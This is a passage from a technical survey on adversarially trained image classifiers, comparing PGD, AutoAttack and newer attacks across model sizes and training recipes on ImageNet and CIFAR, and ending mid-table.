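No single family's result is convincing, since each difference is between 1.5 and 2 standard errors. The combined difference is 3.5 standard errors, which would rarely occur by chance. In a straight-line fit to all eleven networks, with a separate intercept for each family, the gap shrinks by 0.7 points per doubling of parameters, with a standard error of 0.2. The true standard error is probably somewhat larger or smaller, because all the networks were tested on the same images and their mistakes aren't independent.

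Some networks outside the four families don't follow the trend. Wide-ResNet-50 has the same layers as ResNet-50 but more channels, and about 2.7 times the parameters. When Liu and colleagues trained both with the same recipe, the gap was 4.6 points for ResNet-50 and 5.3 for Wide-ResNet-50. In another pair, taken from RobustBench, the gap was 5.2 points for ResNet-50 and 3.5 for Wide-ResNet-50. Either difference could be due to chance.

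The XCiT transformers, also from RobustBench, are a bigger problem for this trend because their gap grows with size, from 2.9 points for S to 3.2 for M and 7.5 for L. Adding the S and L networks to the pooled comparison would cut the total difference from 52 images to 6, erasing the trend.

XCiT-L's PGD score is the probable misprint mentioned earlier. If a long attack is at least as strong as a one-step attack, XCiT-L's true PGD accuracy lies between its 49.6% under AutoAttack and its 55.7% under the one-step attack. In the two smaller XCiT networks, accuracy was 5.6 and 4.6 points lower under 100 steps of PGD than under one step. A similar drop for XCiT-L would put its gap between PGD and AutoAttack at about 0.5 to 1.5 points, in line with the other families.

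The paper shows other signs of errors. It lists Swin-B's accuracy under the one-step attack as 63.2% in one table and 73.4% in another, though the PGD and AutoAttack scores are identical in both. ViT-B's one-step accuracy also differs between tables, at 55.9% and 69.2%. Leaving out XCiT-L is reasonable, but the pooled result depends on that choice until someone repeats the test.

Liu and colleagues also attacked the networks in the l2 norm with a radius of 0.5. The gap between PGD and AutoAttack is only 0.2 to 2.7 points for the networks they trained and the XCiT models, and it shrinks weakly with size. It went from 1.1 points for ConvNeXt-S to 1.0 for ConvNeXt-L and stayed at 0.6 for Swin. Over the four families, the gap falls from 59 to 45 images, or 1.4 standard errors. The attack was mild, leaving the ConvNeXt and Swin networks only 4 to 6 points below their clean accuracy, so few images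 were close enough to the boundary for a better search to matter. PGD also used a step size of 1.0, twice the radius, so it probably searched poorly.

### The training recipe moves the gap at a fixed size

The gap doesn't depend only on size, because networks with the same architecture often have different gaps. Liu and colleagues tested three ResNet-50s from different sources and found gaps of 3.4, 4.6 and 5.2 points. Two versions of ResNet-152 differed more. The one in the table above had a gap of 2.9 points, while an older one had a gap of 7.8. The older network had extra layers that remove noise from its internal features, and it had also been trained at a larger budget.

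Controlled experiments show the effect of individual changes. Liu and colleagues trained Swin-S several times, adding one training technique at a time. The techniques included RandAugment, which randomly distorts the training images, and Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. They also trained Swin-B from different starting weights, including weights from ordinary training on ImageNet-21K and weights from SimMIM, which trains a network to fill in hidden patches of an image. The models in the last two rows, from *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (Mo, Wu and colleagues, 2022), trained for only ten epochs.

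| Network | Recipe | PGD-100, % | AutoAttack, % | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-S | None of these techniques | 50.3 | 48.7 | 1.6 |
| Swin-S | Add RandAugment | 52.0 | 49.7 | 2.3 |
| Swin-S | Add Mixup | 56.8 | 54.9 | 1.9 |
| Swin-S | Add label smoothing | 57.9 | 55.4 | 2.5 |
| Swin-S | Add weight averaging | 58.4 | 55.6 | 2.8 |
| Swin-B | Same techniques, random start | 60.2 | 57.3 | 2.9 |
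| Swin-B | Start from ImageNet-21K weights | 59.2 | 57.4 | 1.8 |
| Swin-B | Start from SimMIM weights | 59.1 | 55.9 | 3.2 |
| ViT-B | Plain adversarial training | 32.9 | 28.8 | 4.1 |
| ViT-B | Add a warm-up | 37.5 | 34.6 | 2.9 |

The better recipe widened Swin-S's gap from 1.6 to 2.8 points, as much as the gap shrank from Swin-S to Swin-L. This increase is 12 images, or 1.8 standard errors, so it is no more certain than the trend with model size in a single family. It still counts against the simple explanation that the trend occurs because a more accurate network automatically has a smaller gap, since the recipe also raised Swin-S's AutoAttack accuracy by 6.9 points.

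Label smoothing may be part of the reason. The three Swin-S runs without it had gaps of 1.6 to 2.3 points, while the five runs with it, including three that also penalised large weights, had gaps of 2.5 to 3.3. Ma and colleagues named label smoothing as a cause of the imbalanced gradients that make PGD fail. These runs are consistent with that claim, although they also differ in other techniques.

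Mo and colleagues use a warm-up that weakens the training attack at the start. While computing the attack, the program ignores the gradient through randomly chosen attention blocks and erases the perturbation on randomly chosen patches. The probability of each starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0 over the first epochs, then training continues with the full attack. The warm-up narrowed the gap from 4.1 to 2.9 points for ViT-B and from 2.4 to 2.3 for Swin-B. They reported accuracies such as 32.93%, which requires at least 10,000 test images, so the change for ViT-B is more than four standard errors, too large to be due to chance.

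The training loss also affects the gap. Mo and colleagues trained three small transformers on CIFAR-10 with two variants of adversarial training, TRADES and MART. MART gives more weight to images the network gets wrong. With 100-step PGD, the gaps were 3.3, 4.0 and 3.5 points after TRADES and 5.0, 5.2 and 5.2 after MART. Switching the loss changed the gap by 1.2 to 1.7 points at the same number of parameters, about as much as two doublings of model size did on ImageNet.

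Starting weights may affect the size trend in ARES-Bench. Liu and colleagues write that starting from ordinary ImageNet-21K weights let them reach their best robustness with a larger network and moderate compute, which suggests that Swin-L, and perhaps ConvNeXt-L, started that way. Swin-B's gap was 1.8 points when it started from those weights, almost the same as Swin-L's 1.6. If Swin-L started from them, most of the narrowing between Swin-B and Swin-L could come from the starting weights.

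If we leave out the two L networks and compare size S with size B for ConvNeXt and Swin, the difference across the four families falls from 52 images to 33, which is 2.1 standard errors. Almost all of the remaining difference comes from the ResNets and ViTs, since the gap narrowed by only 4 images for ConvNeXt and widened by 1 for Swin.

### The trend depends on the loss that PGD uses

PGD on cross-entropy pushes towards several wrong classes at once, while PGD on the margin loss pushes only towards the strongest one, so their gaps to AutoAttack can change differently as networks grow. Mo and colleagues ran both attacks for 20 steps on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using transformers of four designs and several sizes. The designs included DeiT, which has the same architecture as ViT but different starting weights, and ConViT, whose attention starts out behaving somewhat like convolution.

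The table gives the gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy for the smallest and largest network of each design. It omits ConViT without the warm-up because that training largely failed, with AutoAttack accuracies of 30% to 34%.

| Design and sizes | Warm-up | Cross-entropy gap, smallest to largest | Margin-loss gap, smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, S to B | no | 4.5 to 3.9 | 1.9 to 2.1 |
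| ViT, S to B | yes | 4.4 to 3.8 | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| DeiT, Ti to S | no | 4.5 to 4.5 | 1.8 to 2.1 |
| DeiT, Ti to S | yes | 4.3 to 4.2 | 2.1 to 2.2 |
| ConViT, Ti to B | yes | 4.4 to 4.0 | 2.1 to 2.1 |
| Swin, Ti to B | no | 4.0 to 3.3 | 1.8 to 1.3 |
| Swin, Ti to B | yes | 3.6 to 4.0 | 2.3 to 2.3 |

With cross-entropy, the gap narrows in five of the seven comparisons, stays the same in one and widens in one. With the margin loss, it narrows clearly only for Swin without the warm-up, and otherwise stays level or widens slightly. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the standard error of a change is about 0.3 points for cross-entropy and 0.2 for the margin loss. Most of these changes are smaller than two standard errors, and the largest are about two and a half.

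The different results suggest that cross-entropy PGD becomes a better attack as these networks grow, while the number of weaknesses that a margin-loss attack misses hardly changes. The gap may therefore not shrink when measured with the margin loss. ARES-Bench has no margin-loss scores, so its results can't show whether the ImageNet trend also depends on cross-entropy.

Whether a training recipe narrows or widens the gap can depend on the attack's loss. On ImageNet, the warm-up narrowed ViT-B's gap under the cross-entropy loss but widened it from 3.2 to 4.3 points under the margin loss. The margin-loss attack was stronger than the cross-entropy attack on this network without the warm-up, but weaker with it.

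The CIFAR-10 scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues is based on attacks that use the margin loss. They report a one-point gap between this kind of attack and AutoAttack, but the figure comes from Wang, Pang and colleagues and isn't broken down by model size. Even so, a gap this small limits how much the choice of attack could distort the law. If the gap fell from one point to zero between the smallest and the largest network, the law would understate the gain from size by one point over more than five doublings of model size.

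The law isn't accurate enough to estimate the missing gaps, because its error is about as large as the gap itself. It predicts 73.7% accuracy under PGD for their best network, so one would expect about 72.7% under AutoAttack, but the network scored 73.71%. The error may arise because the final networks also trained on some real images.

### A 2019 warning about width

An older study, *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (Sun, Zhu and Lin, 2019), reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about size. It tested progressively wider networks, each with four convolutional and three fully connected layers, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. To remove the effect of clean accuracy, the score counted only images that the network had labelled correctly before the attack.

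Sun and colleagues found that wider networks resisted the fast gradient sign method and PGD better but were more vulnerable to the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack. They concluded that greater capacity does not bring real robustness.

That result is weak evidence about adversarially trained networks, because the networks tested were trained only on clean images. Such networks have almost no robustness to a strong attack at the usual budgets, so there was little real robustness for width to improve. The higher scores under PGD probably came from smaller gradients. Sun and colleagues found that the typical gradient size fell as the networks grew, as expected if wider networks became more confident on clean images and their cross-entropy gradients saturated.

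The comparison also mixes differences in search quality with differences in the loss and the allowed changes. The CW attack in this study looks for a change with a small l2 norm, whereas the fast gradient sign method and standard PGD limit the largest change to any colour value. The "CW" columns in many later papers, including the one by Mo and colleagues, instead report ordinary l-infinity PGD on the margin loss.

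The study remains a useful warning that, without adversarial training, the gap between a gradient attack and a stronger one can widen as networks grow, so a PGD score can overstate a large network's robustness. Adversarial training discourages the extreme confidence that causes the widening, which may be why the gap narrows with size in ARES-Bench.

### Above 200 million parameters

The largest adversarially trained network in ARES-Bench has 198 million parameters, about a fifth as many as ViT-g. The AdvXL scores can't extend the comparison to larger models, because Wang and colleagues measured ViT-H's PGD-20 accuracy after training on 224-pixel images and its AutoAttack accuracy after further training on 336-pixel images. The AutoAttack accuracy is 1.6 points higher, which would be impossible for a single network if AutoAttack is the stronger attack.

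Extending the ARES-Bench trend gives only a rough guess. A decline of 0.7 points per doubling of parameters would take the gap from 1.6 points at 198 million parameters to zero at about a billion. The gap can't meaningfully go below zero, so the decline must slow at some point. If AutoAttack instead broke 30% fewer of the PGD survivors with each doubling, which was the average decline across the four families, ViT-g would have a gap of about 0.8 points. Both guesses assume that recipe and training data don't matter, but they did in the experiments at fixed size.

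If the trend holds, the AdvXL comparisons that use PGD-20 slightly understate the gain from size. ViT-L has about 3.5 times as many parameters as ViT-B (1.8 doublings) and scored 2.2 points higher under PGD-20, with both trained on ImageNet-1K. The difference might be a point larger under AutoAttack. This estimate is too uncertain to use for correcting the figures, but it suggests that the small gains of large networks under PGD are not an artefact of a weak attack.

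The ΔCLIP model from 2025 doesn't fill this gap in the evidence, because its ImageNet test used neither plain PGD nor the full AutoAttack.

The gap would be simple to measure directly, because Wang and colleagues have released the weights of ViT-H and ViT-g. Someone could run PGD and AutoAttack on the same images at the same resolution and count the images that only AutoAttack breaks. The 1,000 images of ARES-Bench would be too few, since gaps of 0.8 and 1.6 points would differ by 8 images, with a standard error of 5. With the usual 5,000 images, the difference would be 40 images with a standard error of 11, which is enough to tell the gaps apart. Running PGD with both cross-entropy and the margin loss would also show whether the trend depends on the loss at this scale.

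## Do attacks stronger than AutoAttack cost large models less?

Measurements so far don't show that large models lose less accuracy to attacks stronger than AutoAttack. Three attacks published since 2024 usually lower accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points beyond AutoAttack, and this drop doesn't change consistently with model size. None of the three research groups compared model sizes, so the comparisons below use the scores they list for individual networks. On ImageNet, the largest of these networks has 198 million parameters.

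The small gap between PGD and AutoAttack on large ImageNet networks would be misleading if both attacks missed the same weaknesses. In that case, a stronger attack should lower the accuracy of larger networks more than that of smaller ones.

### Choosing better target classes

AutoAttack's targeted attacks try only the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. A class with a low logit can still be easy to reach if that logit rises quickly as the image changes. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, therefore ranked the classes by an estimate of their distance:

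$$d_j = \frac{z_y - z_j}{\|\nabla z_y - \nabla z_j\|}$$

The numerator is the correct class's lead over class j, and the denominator is how fast a change to the image can reduce that lead. Suppose dog leads cat by 2 and horse by 5, and one unit of change can reduce the lead over cat by 1 and the lead over horse by 10. The distances are then 2 for cat and 0.5 for horse, so MALT targets horse first, although its logit is lower than cat's.

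MALT computes this distance for the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits and runs AutoAttack's targeted attack against the nearest nine. In two of the published ImageNet examples, it succeeded by targeting the classes with the 18th and 52nd highest logits. Ranking all 1,000 classes instead of 100 did not lower accuracy further.

The formula is exact only for a linear classifier and l2 changes, but on the networks that Melamed and colleagues tested, MALT broke every image that AutoAttack broke and usually a few more. MALT needs at most 1,900 passes through the network per image, compared with 9,727 for AutoAttack. It can't improve the choice of classes on CIFAR-10, where each image has only nine wrong classes.

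### Changing the loss

*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) changes the loss instead. Its loss, the probability margin, is the probability of the most likely wrong class minus the probability of the correct one. Suppose a network is shown a picture of a dog and gives dog a probability of 0.5, cat 0.3 and horse 0.2. Each loss then weights the gradients of the three logits as follows.

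| Loss | Dog | Cat | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.50 | +0.30 | +0.20 |
| Probability margin | −0.40 | +0.36 | +0.04 |
| Margin of logits | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The probability margin gives horse a small weight, which falls to zero as the probability of cat approaches that of dog. The attack can therefore explore several classes early and concentrate on one near the end.

The probability margin attack (PMA) spends the first 25 of its 100 steps on one of the two probabilities alone and the rest on their difference. On ten of the eleven ImageNet networks, accuracy under PMA was within 0.16 points of accuracy under AutoAttack, in about 3% of the running time. PMA+ adds a targeted attack on nine classes. It takes about a quarter of AutoAttack's time and reduced accuracy further than AutoAttack did on all 29 networks tested, across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

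The same experiments help explain why the PGD-to-AutoAttack gap shrinks on larger ImageNet networks. The table gives the gap, in points, between each of four 100-step attacks and AutoAttack for Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXts with convolutional stems.

| Network | Parameters, in millions | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin of logits | PGD, probability margin | PMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 29 | 3.60 | 2.20 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
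| ConvNeXt-S | 50 | 3.04 | 2.29 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 | 2.26 | 2.07 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 | 2.01 | 2.02 | 0.64 | 0.08 |

Only the cross-entropy gap shrinks clearly, as it did for the CIFAR-10 transformers.

### Searching outside the budget

*Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that temporarily searches outside the perturbation budget. At a budget of 8/255, the first ten steps may change a colour value by up to 12/255. The next steps must stay within 8/255, and at step 20 the attack briefly shrinks all changes to at most 4/255. It repeats this cycle every 30 steps with half the previous step size, so the second cycle allows changes of up to 10/255 and the third up to 9/255. The attack clips every candidate image to the true budget before checking whether it fools the network, so it never counts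 an image that exceeds the budget.

This attack also targets several wrong classes in turn. It reduced robust accuracy further than AutoAttack did on 95 of 105 networks, including 13 of 15 on ImageNet, using about 1/38 as many forward passes.

AutoAttack involves randomness, so some of these extra successes could be luck. Pan and colleagues ran AutoAttack with 100 different random seeds on 18 CIFAR-10 images that only their attack had broken on one WRN-28-10. AutoAttack never broke ten of them, and it broke the others in 5% to 47% of the runs. Most of the improvement was therefore not luck, but a rerun of AutoAttack would have broken about two of the 18.

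### The extra drop by model size

The next table shows how many percentage points lower accuracy was under each attack than under AutoAttack, at 4/255 on ImageNet. A negative number means AutoAttack was stronger. Parameter counts exclude the convolutional stem, which adds few.

| Network | Parameters, in millions | MALT | PMA+ | Constraint relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T with stem | 29 | not listed | 0.04 | not listed |
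| ConvNeXt-S with stem | 50 | not listed | 0.07 | not listed |
| ConvNeXt-B with stem | 89 | 0.04 | 0.04 | not listed |
| ConvNeXt-L with stem | 198 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 | not listed | 0.05 | not listed |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 | 0.06 | 0.06 | −0.02 |
| Swin-B | 88 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Swin-L | 197 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| ViT-B with stem | 86 | not listed | 0.09 | not listed |

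The drops in robust accuracy show no pattern with model size. The longest series is PMA+ on four ConvNeXts with stems, where the drop is almost the same at 29 million parameters as at 198 million. For Swin, the drop grows from B to L under two attacks, but only from one image to three under MALT and from three to five under constraint relaxation. In every network in the table, PMA+ succeeded on between 0.07% and 0.17% of the images that had survived AutoAttack.

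Some pairs of CIFAR networks come from the same research group and differ in size. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test sets have 10,000 images each, so 0.01 percentage points is one image.

| Pair, smaller to larger | Dataset | Attack | Drop, smaller | Drop, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 79 to 366 million | CIFAR-10 | Constraint relaxation | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 36 to 267 million | CIFAR-10 | Constraint relaxation | 0.08 | 0.03 |
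| Wang, Pang and colleagues, 36 to 267 million | CIFAR-10 | PMA+ | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| The same pair of designs | CIFAR-10 | Constraint relaxation | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| The same pair of designs | CIFAR-100 | MALT | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| The same pair of designs | CIFAR-100 | PMA+ | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| The same pair of designs | CIFAR-100 | Constraint relaxation | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| XCiT-M to XCiT-L | CIFAR-100 | PMA+ | 0.07 | 0.09 |
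| XCiT-M to XCiT-L | CIFAR-100 | Constraint relaxation | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The drop is smaller for the larger network in five comparisons, larger in three and equal in one. No difference exceeds about 1.5 standard errors. The MALT figures slightly overstate the attack's strength, because Melamed and colleagues ran it five times on each CIFAR-100 network and kept the best result.

AutoAttack's largest overestimates of robust accuracy seem to depend on how the defence works. One CIFAR-10 defence mixes the outputs of a standard and a robust network, and AutoAttack measured its accuracy at 68.06%. Constraint relaxation lowered this to 67.35%, and Xie and colleagues' ensemble of 17 attacks lowered it to 67.07%. The same ensemble lowered the accuracy of the other nine CIFAR-10 networks by only 0.07 to 0.18 points, including 0.16 for the largest, a WRN-106-16.

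These results make it unlikely that AutoAttack misses a weakness that grows with model size in ordinary adversarially trained networks of up to about 200 million parameters. They don't rule it out, because the new attacks also follow gradients, and MALT and PMA+ reuse one of AutoAttack's components. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) makes the related objection that attack ensembles in general leave an unknown gap between their results and the worst case. The benchmark in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) has the same limit, because it scores each attack by how close it comes to the best result of all the tested attacks, which may still be far from the worst case.

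### Testing on a million images

Because PMA takes little compute, Xie and colleagues could test networks on many more images than the 5,000 that RobustBench uses. They built CC1M, a set of a million captioned web images, by removing broken links, icons and outliers from a larger collection. They estimated that AutoAttack would take months on the whole set, so they ran it on a random 10,000 images.

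The CC1M web images have no ImageNet labels, so an attack counted as successful if it changed the network's label for the clean image, whether or not that label made sense. By this measure, which Xie and colleagues call relative robustness, the five best ImageNet networks on RobustBench scored above 59% on ImageNet but below 19% on CC1M.

The gap Xie and colleagues describe between small-scale and large-scale evaluation can't come from the number of images, because accuracy under AutoAttack on the random 10,000 was 16.3% to 17.6%, about the same as under PMA on the full million. The content of the images is the more likely cause. A photograph of a crowded street might fit "cab", "traffic light" or "streetcar", so the network's first choice may have only a small lead, which an attacker can easily reverse.

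The size advantage also disappeared on these images. Swin-L led Swin-B by 3.0 points under AutoAttack on ImageNet, but on the 10,000 web images they scored 16.30% and 16.54%. Each web score has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the difference is within sampling error. This is only one pair of models, but some of the benefit of size may be specific to images like those in training.

Attack choice also mattered more on the million web images, where relative robustness was 3.6 to 11.9 points lower under PMA than under PGD with cross-entropy.

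### How much a one-point difference means at 5,000 images

Two networks tested on the same images share much of their luck, so the error of their difference depends on how often exactly one of them is right. If network A alone is right on b images and network B alone on c images out of n, then

$$\text{difference} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

For example, if A alone is right on 275 of 5,000 images and B alone on 225, A leads by 50 images, or 1 point. The standard error is about 22 images, or 0.45 points, so the true lead is probably between 0.1 and 1.9 points. The next table shows how this changes with the share of images on which exactly one network is right. The last row treats the two scores as independent and assumes 60% accuracy.

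| Images on which exactly one network is right | Standard error, 5,000 images | Standard error, 50,000 images | 1-point lead at 5,000 images, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.32 | 0.10 | 3.2 |
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.14 | 2.2 |
| 20% | 0.63 | 0.20 | 1.6 |
| Independent scores | 0.98 | 0.31 | 1.0 |

Published scores allow a rough check. Pan and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the first 5,000 ImageNet validation images. Xie and colleagues don't state how many they used, but scores such as 58.31% are impossible with 5,000 images, since each image changes the score by 0.02 percentage points. They probably used all 50,000.

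| Network | AutoAttack, first 5,000 images | AutoAttack, larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 59.56 | 57.26 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 58.48 | 56.42 |
| ConvNeXt-L with stem | 57.70 | 55.86 |
| Swin-B | 56.16 | 54.30 |

Every score is about two points (three standard errors) lower on the larger set. The first 5,000 images may be easier than the rest, or the two groups may have prepared the images differently. The networks rank in the same order in both columns, and Swin-L's lead over ConvNeXt-L changes only from 1.1 to 0.8 points. Scores from different test sets shouldn't be compared directly, but a lead measured on one set carries over fairly well.

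Software versions also affect measured accuracy. When Melamed and colleagues reran AutoAttack with newer versions of the libraries, these four networks scored 0.3 to 0.4 points higher than in Pan and colleagues' test, a change of 13 to 20 images. MALT's advantage on them was one to three images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a shortened AutoAttack that leaves out FAB and runs 40 steps instead of 100, which raises its accuracies by about half a point over RobustBench's. All these errors are larger than the extra drop from any of the three attacks on these ImageNet networks.

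### The largest networks remain untested

On CIFAR-10, researchers have run the stronger attacks on networks with more than 300 million parameters, including Bartoldson and colleagues' best one. The ImageNet tests include no vision transformer larger than ViT-B. None of the three papers lists a result for ΔCLIP or for AdvXL's ViT-H or ViT-g, whose records Wang and colleagues measured with AutoAttack.

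The attack papers chose their networks from RobustBench, which had 30 robust ImageNet networks at 4/255 according to *VanillaBench* (2026). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) ranks a Swin-L first on that leaderboard. AdvXL's ViT-g scores 71.0%, far above any Swin-L in the attack papers, so the AdvXL networks are probably missing from the leaderboard. That would explain why nobody has tested them with these stronger attacks.

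Testing ViT-g with MALT would take much less compute than the original evaluation, since MALT needs about a fifth of AutoAttack's passes and the weights are public. But with 5,000 images, the test could detect only a large effect. Swin-L lost three images to MALT, and ViT-g would have to lose about ten before the difference could be distinguished from chance.

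## Do larger models keep more accuracy above the training budget?

Larger models usually keep a slightly larger share of their robust accuracy when the test budget exceeds the training budget, but their lead over smaller models in percentage points tends to shrink. On ImageNet, a residual network with 127 million parameters keeps 44% of its robust accuracy when the budget doubles from 4/255 to 8/255, and one with 26 million keeps 41%. Redesigning the smaller network without enlarging it raises its retention to 46%. Across about 20 networks trained with one recipe, accuracy at 4/255 predicts retention well, and including network size doesn't measurably improve the prediction. These figures come from PGD attacks in 2023, on networks much smaller than today's largest.

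### Networks trained at 4/255 and attacked at 8/255

*Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a study of which design choices make convolutional networks robust, reports the most complete scores. It compares ordinary residual networks with redesigned versions of about the same size or smaller. The redesigned networks have more layers in the middle stages and fewer channels in each layer, and they shrink the image less abruptly at the start. They also rescale each channel using a summary of the whole image and replace the usual activation function (ReLU) with a smooth one (SiLU).

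The training budget was almost certainly 4/255. *RobArch* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on the same networks, copied the training configuration of an existing ResNet-50 and Wide-ResNet-50, which Liu and colleagues list among the networks trained at 4/255. The three redesigned networks have identical scores in both papers, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

The next table gives percent accuracy under 100-step PGD on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The final 2 in WRN-50-2 and WRN-101-2 means that the main layers have twice the usual number of channels. The WRN-50-2 scores come from earlier work.

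| Network | Parameters, in millions | 4/255 | 8/255 | Points lost | Retention, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 38.96 | 15.83 | 23.13 | 40.6 |
| ResNet-101 | 45 | 43.17 | 18.31 | 24.86 | 42.4 |
| WRN-50-2 | 69 | 41.24 | 16.29 | 24.95 | 39.5 |
| WRN-101-2 | 127 | 45.27 | 19.95 | 25.32 | 44.1 |
| Redesigned ResNet-50 | 26 | 47.77 | 21.77 | 26.00 | 45.6 |
| Redesigned ResNet-101 | 46 | 49.30 | 23.01 | 26.29 | 46.7 |
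| Redesigned WRN-101-2 | 104 | 51.03 | 25.31 | 25.72 | 49.6 |

Retention rises with size in both groups, except at WRN-50-2. That network, which differs from ResNet-50 only in its doubled width, scores 2.3 points higher than ResNet-50 at 4/255 but only 0.5 points higher at 8/255.

The differences are too large to come from the choice of test images. About 20,000 images survive the attack at 4/255 on each network, which gives retention a standard error of about 0.35 points. Variation between training runs also seems small. When Peng and colleagues repeatedly trained and tested a ResNet-50 with a faster recipe, the standard deviation was 0.15 points at 4/255 and 0.12 at 8/255.

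Design mattered more than size. The redesigned ResNet-50 has a fifth as many parameters as the ordinary WRN-101-2, but it is more accurate at both budgets and has higher retention.

### Whether the lead grows depends on the measure

For the same networks, the answer depends on whether accuracies are compared by difference in percentage points or by ratio. The next table gives the difference and then the ratio between the accuracies of the largest and smallest networks in each group.

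| Comparison | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks, lead in points | 5.4 | 6.6 | 6.3 | 4.1 |
| Ordinary networks, ratio | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.16 | 1.26 |
| Redesigned networks, lead in points | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Redesigned networks, ratio | 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.07 | 1.16 |

Measured in percentage points, the larger ordinary network's lead shrinks by a third between 4/255 and 8/255, while the larger redesigned network's lead stays about the same. Measured as a ratio, both leads grow.

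A little algebra shows how a shrinking lead can go with a rising retention. Let S₄ and S₈ be the smaller network's accuracies at 4/255 and 8/255, and let c₄ and c₈ be the larger network's leads. The larger network's retention is then

$$R_{\text{large}} = \frac{S_8 + c_8}{S_4 + c_4}$$

This fraction always lies between S₈/S₄, the smaller network's retention, and c₈/c₄, the share of the lead that remains. The larger network therefore has higher retention whenever its lead shrinks by a smaller factor than the smaller network's accuracy does. ResNet-50 keeps 41% of its accuracy, and WRN-101-2 keeps 65% of its lead over ResNet-50, so WRN-101-2 has higher retention even though its lead in points shrinks.

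Larger models' lead in percentage points must shrink at some budget. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change every pixel value by more than half its range can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. No classifier, whatever its size, can then do better than guessing.

The larger network's advantage can also be measured as the extra perturbation budget it withstands at equal accuracy. Linear interpolation between the measured points puts WRN-101-2 at 38.96%, ResNet-50's accuracy at 4/255, when the budget is about 5.0/255. At 8/255, WRN-101-2 is as accurate as ResNet-50 at about 7.3/255. For the redesigned pair, the shift is about 0.5/255 at both budgets. Each doubling of parameters therefore adds between 0.25/255 and 0.45/255 to the budget a network withstands at equal accuracy.

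That gain is small compared with the accuracy lost when the perturbation budget doubles. If the rate held, a network would need at least nine doublings in size, from 26 million to more than 13 billion parameters, to be as accurate at 8/255 as the small one is at 4/255. An extrapolation this long is unreliable, but it gives a sense of scale.

### Whole curves in ARES-Bench

Liu and colleagues plotted complete robustness curves under AutoAttack for their ResNets, ConvNeXts, ViTs and Swins, and for XCiT transformers from RobustBench. For each curve, they used binary search to find the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds on each of their 1,000 test images. The accuracy at any budget is the share of images that need a larger budget for the attack to succeed.

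They describe the curves of similar architectures as parallel, with the larger model generally on top. If "parallel" means a constant lead in percentage points, the larger model must also retain a larger share of its accuracy. For example, Swin-L leads Swin-S by 6.7 points at 4/255, with 62.3% against 55.6%. If Swin-S kept 30% accuracy at 8/255 and the lead held, Swin-L would keep 36.7%. Swin-L would then retain 59% of its 4/255 accuracy, and Swin-S 54%.

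The 30% in that example is invented, because the paper's tables for l-infinity attacks stop at the training budget and it gives accuracies above 4/255 only as plots. The plots are therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. A curve based on 1,000 images also has a standard error of about 1.5 points where accuracy is near 35%, so it would be hard to see a lead narrow by one point.

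Liu and colleagues also found nearly parallel curves when they changed the training recipe of a Swin-S or the starting weights of a Swin-B, rather than model size. The curves were in the same order as the scores at 4/255. A better recipe and a larger network seem to move the curve in much the same way. The crossing they single out involves a ResNet-152 trained at a larger budget, which is a different change from increasing model size.

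Liu and colleagues also tested normally trained networks, whose training budget is zero, so every attack exceeds it. They report that the curves for networks of different sizes lie close together, which they attribute to the poor robustness of all these networks. Some of the networks that were most accurate on clean images, including Swin-B and XCiT-L, lost accuracy fastest as the attack budget grew. Size seems to help against larger budgets only when adversarial training has already made a network somewhat robust.

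### Is there a cliff at the training budget?

Mądry and colleagues ran the best-known early sweep of test budgets in 2017. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and another on MNIST with a budget of 0.3 (pixel values scaled from 0 to 1), then attacked both with PGD at many budgets. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply soon after the test budget passed the training budget. The sweep didn't compare network sizes, so it can't show whether accuracy falls less in a larger network.

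Accuracy falls above the training budget because the training loss counts only perturbations within that budget and does not reward correct labels on larger ones. The accuracy that remains comes from images that the network classifies with a margin larger than the training budget.

How sharply accuracy falls above the training budget depends on the data. MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, so a network can ignore any change that leaves dark pixels clearly dark and light pixels clearly light. Such a network would tolerate every change up to some limit and then fail on most images at once, which may be why accuracy on MNIST drops so sharply.

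On ImageNet, accuracy shows no such sharp drop between 4/255 and 8/255, at least for the networks of Peng and colleagues. The next table divides the accuracy lost in each interval by the interval's width.

| Network | Points lost per 1/255, clean to 2/255 | 2/255 to 4/255 | 4/255 to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
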